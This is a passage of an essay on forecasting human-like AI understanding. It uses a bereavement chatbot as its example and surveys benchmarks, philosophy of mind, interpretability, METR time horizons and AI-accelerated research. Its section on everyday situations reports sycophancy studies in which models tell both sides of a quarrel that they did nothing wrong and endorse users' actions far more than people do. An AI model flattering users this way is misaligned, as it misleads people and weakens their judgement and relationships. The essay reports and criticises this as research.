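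Today's models reason at length and can number each letter before they start, which removes much of the difficulty Webb's team identified. ARC-AGI-2 is also a harder test of the same kind, and models now do better on it than the average person. Mitchell's own group has moved on to how models reach their answers. For *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), it gave o3 and other reasoning models simple grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. The best models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text. But their rules relied on accidental features, such as the numbers that stood for colours, more often than people's rules did, and such a rule can give the right answer in one puzzle and fail in the next. (Whether any of this counts as understanding is a further question.)

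### Social and everyday situations

Models do very well on standard tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five of these tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. In one question, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it, and the best of the four responses is for Michael to talk to his manager. This is nearly the same as the daughter's question about the colleague who takes credit for her work.

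The tests existed before the models did, so developers may have trained on some of the questions. To partly address this, the researchers had ChatGPT-4 write new questions and gave both versions to 467 people, who found them about equally difficult. A model that can write a sound new question has learned more than a list of answers. But choosing the best of four responses is easier than composing one, and a stolen idea is a familiar problem in offices, so a question about one is a weak test of how a model handles new situations.

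Results on altered problems are less encouraging. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (2025), Shelly Soffer and colleagues changed a well-known riddle in which a boy and his father are in a car accident and the surgeon says "I can't operate on him, he's my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The researchers stated outright that the surgeon was his father, and some models still said it was his mother. They also changed the usual dilemma about parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child, so that the parents had agreed to it. Many models still discussed whether to overrule a refusal.

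The same mistake could easily hurt the daughter. Thousands of people have written about relatives who felt guilty after staying away from a care home because they were busy or because of an old quarrel. If a griefbot's model defaults to that familiar story, it may tell her to forgive herself for neglect, even though the law had forbidden the visit. Soffer's team used only a few examples and chose them to expose the problem, so we can't estimate from their results how often it happens.

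In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct answer in 68 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for o3-mini and 38 for the worst-affected of the six models. The two models with the smallest drops were the ones trained to reason at length. Doctors might also do worse when the familiar answer disappears, so without their scores we can't tell how much of the fall is peculiar to machines.

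*SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, found a different gap. GPT-4o could identify what a person didn't know, but without prompting it often failed to use this to predict or judge their behaviour. The researchers wrote short stories in which a person lacks some crucial fact. In one, Mary picks up a sealed tube of crisps in a shop, unaware that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always identified that Mary was unaware of the mould. But it correctly predicted what such people would do next, such as pay for the crisps, only 49.5% of the time, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable only 15.3% of the time. When the researchers reminded it of its own answer about what the person knew, and prompted it to reason, these scores rose to 93.5% and 94.7%. A griefbot with the same gap could acknowledge that nobody had known how ill the grandmother was and still blame the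 daughter for not going.

People who ask about their own lives usually hope for a particular answer, and models' tendency to give it may be the most serious weakness for griefbots. *ELEPHANT* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this tendency using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team presented conflicts from each side, and in 48% of cases models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. If the daughter's aunt complained to the same griefbot that her niece had let an old woman die alone, it might well agree with her too.

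Quarrels are among the most familiar things in a model's training data, so this isn't a failure to recognise a new situation. Developers probably cause much of this behaviour by rewarding replies that users like. But it makes a sensible, sympathetic answer to the daughter poor evidence that the griefbot has weighed what happened. In another study from 2025, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng's team found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted that model more. User satisfaction is therefore a bad measure of whether a griefbot handles such situations well.

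All these social tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, given the gains from reasoning in Bedi's results and from prompting in Gu's. For current models, the best evidence about everyday tasks comes from office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 97.7% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

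### Where this leaves the two views

Tests on unfamiliar problems have most weakened the sceptical claim that programs which learn from examples cannot work out anything really new. Roy-Chowdhury's complaint about memorised routines was fair for many systems in 2021, but it no longer describes the best models on problems with clear rules and quick feedback. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3's creators took AI scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI was from human-like adaptability. Within six months, a model had nearly perfect results. Anyone who holds the fifty-year view now needs to explain why success in small artificial worlds should take decades to extend to everyday situations.

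Sceptics do have such a reason. ARC Prize says the games in its own test have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The daughter's question has no fixed rules or definite goal. Sceptics also expect surprising mistakes on unusual cases, and the failures on altered riddles and Epoch's office tasks fit that expectation. For the near-term view, the results make rapid progress on any well-defined test very likely, but they do not show whether that progress carries over to situations nobody has turned into a test.

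Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, the next version of the test, is planned for early 2027 and will require solvers to invent new ideas. First-day scores will matter more than scores a year later, because developers will not yet have trained on the format. A high first-day score would be strong evidence of general ability, but a low one would be harder to interpret because the designers are looking for tasks that current models fail.

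A better test for griefbots would use problems from real life. Researchers could ask several hundred people to describe the last personal problem they faced that had no obvious precedent, and keep only events that happened after the models' training ended. For each problem, the researchers would write a second version with one decisive change, such as whether the care home had allowed visits, and a third told from the other side of the problem. Ordinary adults and AI models would answer all three, and judges would rate the replies without knowing who wrote them. The models would run with the same memory and instructions as a product on sale.

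Roy-Chowdhury's problem would be largely solved for conversation if models matched people on the first attempt, changed their advice when the decisive fact changed, and kept it the same when the speaker changed. These results would have to hold across several new sets of problems, in case a developer had trained for the first. If scores fell with each new set and recovered only after developers had trained for it, the sceptics would be right that models still learn one kind of case at a time.

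Average scores would not be enough, because a single cruel or absurd reply can do lasting harm. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one reply in a thousand is bad, researchers would need people to read about 3,000 replies and find no bad ones. If the true rate of bad replies is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p.

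## Whether good answers amount to understanding

Suppose a griefbot passed that test and gave 3,000 replies to new personal problems without a bad one. Some researchers would conclude that it understood the people who wrote to it. Others would say it had only become very good at producing the right words, and some of them would say the same after three million replies. If a survey asked when AI will have human-like understanding, the two groups would give very different dates.

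### Three standards

Melanie Mitchell defines understanding in a way that researchers can test. For her, its core is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation," according to Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*. By this standard, a griefbot understands the daughter if it keeps giving sensible answers in unfamiliar cases, however it produces them.

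Mitchell also thinks people manage this by using concepts, which are mental models of things such as situations and events, to work out what causes what and what would happen if they acted differently. Including this explanation in the definition of understanding gives a stricter standard, the inner-model standard. To meet it, the griefbot must contain some representation of the lockdown, the care home and what the daughter knew at the time, and its reply must depend on that representation. A program that happened to have a suitable reply stored would not meet the standard.

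The experience standard instead requires that words mean something to the program itself, either because it has dealt with the things they refer to or because it has a point of view from which those things matter. A program has not lost anybody, unlike most people who talk about grief.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the arguments over whether language models understand language in any humanlike sense. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), it gives no definition of its own but calls for one that allows "different modes of understanding", since a machine's understanding might differ from a person's.

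### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that good answers don't amount to understanding. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to claims about story-reading programs built by Roger Schank's group at Yale. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger, although the story doesn't say whether he did. Some people concluded from such answers that the program literally understood the story.

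Searle's argument runs as follows:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the rules a program.
2. He follows the rules and hands back symbols. To the people outside, these are answers as good as a native speaker's.
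3. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program.
4. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

Searle grants that a program could answer perfectly, so he could accept the earliest date anyone has proposed for human-like conversation and still deny that the program understands. He thought that some machines can think, because he counted brains as machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denied only that a machine could ever understand simply by running the right program.

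The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six standard replies. According to the systems reply, which best fits language models, the man is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised all of this and did the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

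This answer is weaker than it looks. A man could memorise a chess program as rules about strings of digits and beat strong players without knowing he was playing chess. His ignorance wouldn't show that the rules contained nothing about chess. Our sense of what the man would notice is also a poor guide at the scale of a language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and does roughly two calculations with each of them for every word or part of a word it produces. If the man did these calculations himself at one a second, he would need about 11,000 years to produce the first word of a reply.

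Searle objected, fairly, that supporters of the systems reply assume that the system understands. Their only evidence is its good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. Evidence about a program's inner workings would not have persuaded him either, since the man in the room could carry out those steps too. Searle's argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that a griefbot could meet the reliability standard. It rules out something more only if one shares his intuition about the man.

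### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make an argument that, unlike Searle's, leads to a prediction about behaviour. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the expression to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A model that learns only by predicting text is given an enormous number of expressions but no intents, so it cannot learn which intent goes with which expression.

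In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the things they write about, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

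The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when A sent similar-looking messages. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to send.

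Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which generated the response "You're not going to get away with this!" A chatbot of 2026 would give A sensible advice about bears, so the argument has turned out to be a poor prediction of behaviour. Bender and Koller had argued that more text wouldn't be enough, because people constantly think of new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a system doesn't need to memorise them all if it can work out new responses from what it has learned.

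The best reply to the octopus argument takes Sutskever's point about predicting people's words and applies it to physical things. People write that a rope snapped because ropes do snap, and they rarely write that one melted in the sun, so a model of how ropes behave may help a system predict text more than memorised sentences would. The octopus had only two people's chat to learn from, whereas a language model has also learned from engineering manuals and survival guides.

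Bender and Koller restrict their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from computer code paired with tests of what the code does. Most leading models now also learn from pictures and from problems whose answers can be checked, so the argument no longer applies directly to them.

The point about A's share of the work still holds. The octopus is very close to a griefbot, since it has learned from one person's messages and answers in that person's place. If a father's griefbot tells his daughter "you did what you could", she will naturally hear an intention to comfort her, which her father would have had but the program may not.

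### What researchers find inside models

Researchers can check whether learning to predict text leads a model to represent the things the text is about. Board games provided some of the early evidence, because a game has a definite position at every moment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 study by Karvonen of a model trained to produce chess games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Karvonen found a detailed encoding of the eight-by-eight board inside the model, along with an estimate of the opponent's playing strength.

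A model might not use an encoding that researchers find in it, so they also need to change the encoding and see whether the output changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with several versions of Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers wanted to know which patterns in these numbers correspond to words that the model is in a position to use. For each layer ℓ they calculated

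J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ alters h_final, either at the same point in the text or later. Averaging over 1,000 prompts picks out words that the model could use if the occasion arose, even if it isn't about to. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

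Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

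The researchers also swapped the answers themselves to test whether the pattern for "spider" simply contained the number 8. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers than swapping the number, so the model had apparently identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

The researchers also tested whether a model uses the same concept for different purposes. They replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and made similar swaps for months, animals and number words. The answer changed as it should in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Some failures may come from the limits of the lens, which only picks up concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and the model may represent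 numbers differently.

A test with Spanish passages is more worrying for griefbots. After the researchers replaced the model's internal concept of "Spanish" with "French", it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It used the concept to answer questions about the language but not to write in it. When the researchers suppressed the most active concepts in another experiment, the model still wrote fluently and judged the sentiment of a text well, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression. A griefbot might therefore write smoothly in the father's manner without drawing on any concept of what the daughter had been through, and she could not tell this from its style.

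These results are good evidence that some models partly meet the inner-model standard. However, a concept such as "spider" is much simpler than a model of a situation. To answer the daughter properly, a program would have to combine several facts, including what the law said, how ill her grandmother was, and who knew it. In a separate part of the external commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers find strong evidence that the models have concepts they can use flexibly. The researchers are not yet convinced that these concepts form a unified stream, which would make it easier for a model to keep an evolving picture of one situation.

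### Correct definitions, wrong uses

Other researchers have found models that explain an idea correctly and then fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

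The researchers argue that exams work for people because a few questions are enough to expose a misunderstanding. For example, a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example correctly. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that only a person with f* could answer without a mistake. But a language model may misunderstand in ways that no person does, so it can answer every keystone question correctly while its own interpretation, f, differs from f* elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham settlements known as Potemkin villages.

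"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met certain conditions, and equally often when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time (the published failure rate is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1). The examples of biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, which is fairly close to what the daughter wants to know.

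The study's weak point is its assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. The researchers count a correct definition as passing the keystone, and they treat it as true by definition that a person who passes can use the concept. But plenty of people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and can't write one, and people who can explain the sunk cost fallacy still sit through bad films because they paid for the ticket. Some of the failures may therefore reflect an ordinary gap between knowing a concept and applying it. The rhyming failure is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4o could recognise the mistake it had just made.

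The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Training a model to reason at length did not reliably help. DeepSeek-R1, the only one known for such training, was the best at recognising examples but tied for worst at editing them.

The lens results and the potemkin results conflict less than they seem to, because a model may have a concept that guides its answers to some questions but not others. If so, the inner-model standard is a matter of degree, and a program can meet it for countries but not for rhyme. A griefbot could likewise define neglect correctly and still call it neglect when the daughter obeyed the law, much as models in the altered-problem tests answered as if they had been given the familiar version of a dilemma.

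### Experience and a point of view

Neither group of studies settles whether a griefbot could meet the experience standard. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work with the lens, note that Claude has no body in a particular place that could feel pleasure or pain. It also has no lasting memory of events, since a conversation doesn't change its weights. They think it probably has no sense of being the same self over time.

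Interviewed for *When AI Says, 'I Love You,' Does It Mean It?* (Williamson, 2023), the philosopher Nikolina Cetic, then a doctoral student, argued that some models have representations that mean something without anyone outside interpreting them. But she didn't think models could love or hope, because those states also represent how we want the world to be, and we have them because we act in the world as well as learn about it. She wasn't sure this difference would remain once learning programs controlled bodies that act in complex ways.

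Some researchers doubt that understanding requires anything extra. Dehaene and Naccache quote Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that words refer to things when they "act like" those things, and that there is then thinking behind them. They find his reliance on behaviour risky and prefer to look inside the system. But they also suspect that once scientists can explain how conscious information is processed, no further mystery will remain about what an experience feels like. Butlin and his colleagues saw the same results but remain very uncertain whether language models have any experiences. Until researchers agree on what would count as evidence of experience, forecasts that use it as the standard will mostly reflect philosophical opinion.

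### One forecast, three dates

To see how much the choice of standard matters, imagine a group of researchers who agree on the following invented forecast:

- In 2029, griefbots will match ordinary adults on new personal problems at the first attempt, and will keep doing so on fresh sets of problems.
- In 2041, researchers will be able to find a representation of a user's whole situation inside a griefbot. If they change one fact in it, every answer that depends on the fact will change correctly.
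- Griefbots will always be programs on ordinary computers, with no bodies and no lives outside their conversations.

AI will respond to new situations with human-like understanding in 2029 by the reliability standard and in 2041 by the inner-model standard. Someone who holds the experience standard and agrees with Searle about programs would say it never will. The researchers who give these different answers would make the same predictions about every test and every product.

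Readers of a survey could easily mistake differences over what counts as understanding for a dispute about technology. Suppose three of five respondents use the reliability standard and answer 2029, while the other two use the experience standard and answer "never". The median is 2029. If one of the first three switches to the inner-model standard and answers 2041 instead, the median moves to 2041, although nobody has changed their mind about what machines will do. The HLMI surveys largely avoid this problem because their questions are about tasks, though their dates also shift with the wording.

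The choice of standard explains only part of the disagreement between the fifty-year view and the near-term view. LeCun and Legg, for example, disagree about what large language models can become, and events could prove one of them wrong. But in 2021, someone who privately thought "never" might well have said "50-plus years" when asked for a number.

### Which standard fits which purpose

If the daughter wants advice about her colleague, or help thinking through what happened in 2020, she needs the program to be reliable. Sound advice is useful to her whatever went on inside the program, just as a good book about bereavement would help her without understanding anything.

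A developer or regulator deciding whether to trust the program with thousands of strangers has more reason to care about its inner models. Tests can only sample the cases someone thought to include, and users will bring others. If researchers can show that a griefbot's answers depend on the right facts, they have some reason to expect good answers in cases they haven't tested. They would still need the tests, because a program can represent the facts correctly and still give a cruel reply.

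Advice can be good whatever its source, but a griefbot's "I forgive you" or "I love you" is true only if the program has a point of view and means it, even though the words can be comforting either way. The experience standard therefore matters for these replies, and good performance on personal problems would not show that a griefbot meets it.

The claim that the daughter's father is "still here" needs still more support. A program could have experiences and feelings of its own and not be him. Even if the octopus had understood every word that A sent, B would not have been talking to A after the cable was cut. A company would have to show that the program continues the life of the man who died in 2019, and even human-like understanding in every sense would not establish that.

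## Whether progress will continue or needs new ideas

Two people can judge griefbots by the same standard and read the same test results, yet one predicts 2029 and the other 2075. The first assumes AI will keep improving at its recent pace, while the second thinks present methods lack something nobody has invented yet. They may also demand different levels of reliability, or disagree about how much AI is speeding up AI research.

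### The time-horizon trend

People who expect progress to continue often extend METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results. In simplified form, the curve is

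P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

In January, METR (2026) put this horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the same tasks. Shorter measurements are also rough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

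The measured pace of growth depends on the start date. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks also matters, since METR's older task set gave 109 days since 2024.

METR published harder tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by that measure, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

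Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The sampling problem affects the individual figures more than the trend. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The objection about contrived tasks is more serious, because progress on tidy tasks may not carry over to untidy ones.

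### How reliable is reliable enough

Succeeding half the time is a low standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure reliability, and he considers unreliability the main problem with these systems. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The early Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%.

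METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. We can still estimate it crudely from the curve. If we take Mythos's 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours, its 80% horizon implies that b is about 0.84. Its 99% horizon would then be roughly four minutes, and its 99.9% horizon about 16 seconds.

This huge drop need not mean a long delay. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the others, since the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. If so, a 99% horizon of four minutes would reach 16 hours after about eight doublings, or a little over two and a half years at four months each. Someone who trusts the trend can therefore require far more reliability and still expect it by about 2030, while someone who expects it only in the 2070s has to doubt the trend itself.

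A griefbot also has different requirements from an AI used for programming. It needs an extremely low failure rate on short tasks that a computer can't grade, which METR's horizon doesn't measure. It doesn't need a long horizon, because a friend could answer the daughter's question about her grandmother in ten minutes.

### If the trend continues

Suppose that what matters is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes

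log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7 doublings

Seven doublings take 28 months at four months each, or 49 months at seven months each. Counting from May 2026, that gives September 2028 or June 2030. Starting from a 40-hour week in September 2026 and using the newer doubling time of 3.6 months gives about May 2028.

The trend model doesn't account for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that AI companies have released about their own work to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. The task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and he finds that the gap is widening.

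A constant gap of 33 times would take only five more doublings to close, so the gap's size matters less than Naam's claim that it is widening. OpenAI's figures support him less clearly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on the shorter ones, so the length of task that agents could handle at that low success rate roughly doubled, or more, in seven months. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the gain may not be real.

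### If a discovery is missing

Now suppose that present methods will never be enough, and that someone has to discover something first. If the chance of the discovery is the same every year, call it q, the probability that it comes within t years is

1 − (1 − q)^t

With q at 1.4%, this reaches 50% after about 49 years, close to the fifty-year view. With q at 7%, it takes a little under 10 years, close to Karpathy's estimate. The choice of q therefore moves the median by about four decades, but nobody can measure q, and few people could say why they prefer one value to the other.

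The wait also depends on how many discoveries AI needs. If it needs two, each with a 7% chance per year, the median wait is roughly 23 years if researchers must make one before they can start on the other, and about 17 years if they can look for both at once.

The model treats the chance q as constant, but q should rise as the field grows. More people and computing power now go into AI than in any earlier decade, and AI systems help with the work. The model also leaves out the time between a discovery and a dependable product. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and ChatGPT came five years later.

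### Mixing the two

A forecaster who isn't sure which model is right can give the trend a weight of w and the missing discovery a weight of 1 − w. Under the table's assumptions, the event comes between 2028 and 2030 if the trend holds. If it doesn't, the event comes as soon as the discovery is made, which has a 1.4% chance of happening each year from the end of 2026.

| Weight on the trend | Chance by end of 2031 | 50% chance by | Chance of after 2071 |
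|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 2060 | 42% |
| 40% | 44% | 2039 | 32% |
| 60% | 63% | 2030 | 21% |

These three forecasters accept the same two models and the same numbers within them, but their medians are up to thirty years apart. The middle forecaster gives a 25% chance by about 2030 and doesn't reach 75% until 2089. The median of 2039 hides this wide spread, because 2039 is an unlikely year under either model.

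### What might be missing

People on both sides mention continual learning most often as the ability that might require new ideas. A person gets better at a new job over months, but a language model's weights stay fixed after training unless developers train it further. Further training can damage what the model learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage, writes facts that follow from it, and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that lead to better answers later. Without the passage in view, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47% after training on its own notes. But it still forgot earlier material. As it studied one passage after another, it got worse at answering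 questions about the earlier ones.

Saved notes can make up for some of the lack of continual learning, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest, and they may be enough for conversation. They are less likely to be enough for a job in which a person slowly develops a feel for what works. The lack is therefore a serious obstacle to automating all work but a smaller one to answering the daughter well.

The other leading candidate is learning from physical experience, which is central to LeCun's case. In 2025 he and his colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on only about 62 hours of robot video, it could plan the movements of a robot arm in laboratories it had never seen. It picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that a machine can learn useful physical knowledge by watching,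 but the model is still far less capable than a four-year-old in an unfamiliar house.

Judgement may be a more relevant weakness for griefbots. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task closer than any coding task to weighing the daughter's duty to her grandmother. It is unclear whether better judgement needs a discovery or just better training. Developers have so far put less effort into work that a computer can't check.

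### Chips, data and power

The trend has depended on companies using much more computing power each year, and this can't go on indefinitely. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 required. It expected electricity and the supply of chips to be the tightest limits.

Slower growth in computing would slow the trend but not end it. Suppose half of recent progress came from more computing and half from better methods. If computing stopped growing, a four-month doubling time would become eight months, and the seven doublings would take 56 months instead of 28. A fast trend reaches 2,000 hours before 2030, while a slow one runs into the limits on computing growth before it gets there and slows further.

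Training data is another limit. Epoch estimated in 2024 that developers would use up public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Practice problems with checkable answers can make up for the shortage in mathematics and code but not in advice to the bereaved, so it could hold back griefbots while programming agents keep improving.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, each doubling could take less time than the one before. Zvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in this process have large effects on dates. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, seven doublings take 21 months. If each later one instead takes 10% more time, because the remaining problems are harder, seven doublings take 38 months.

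The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and published their report on 5 November 2026. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own index of AI capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Their best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, 80,000 Hours reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

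Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, and that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. The case also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a steady pace with one jump, at Mythos. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

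Other companies' results are less dramatic. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 that Epoch measured from late 2024. That is about 17% faster, though the periods differ slightly. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind its latest models, although some who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with a coding agent.

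METR has also compared what people and agents achieve for the same money in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two agents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5% with up to $10,000 per run. At that rate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer ones may do better.

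Anthropic's employees said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress was only about twice as fast. They may have overestimated, and they had used that model for only part of the year. A bottleneck could also explain the difference. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half alone, the whole goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.8 times faster

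Even if the first half of the research work took no time, research would only double in speed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) names computing power and tasks that are hard to automate as possible bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic also redacted that analysis.

Based on the evidence, a real speed-up at Anthropic is likely. There is much weaker evidence that this speed-up will cause further speed-ups, which forecasts of enormous change in 2027 depend on.

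### Pauses

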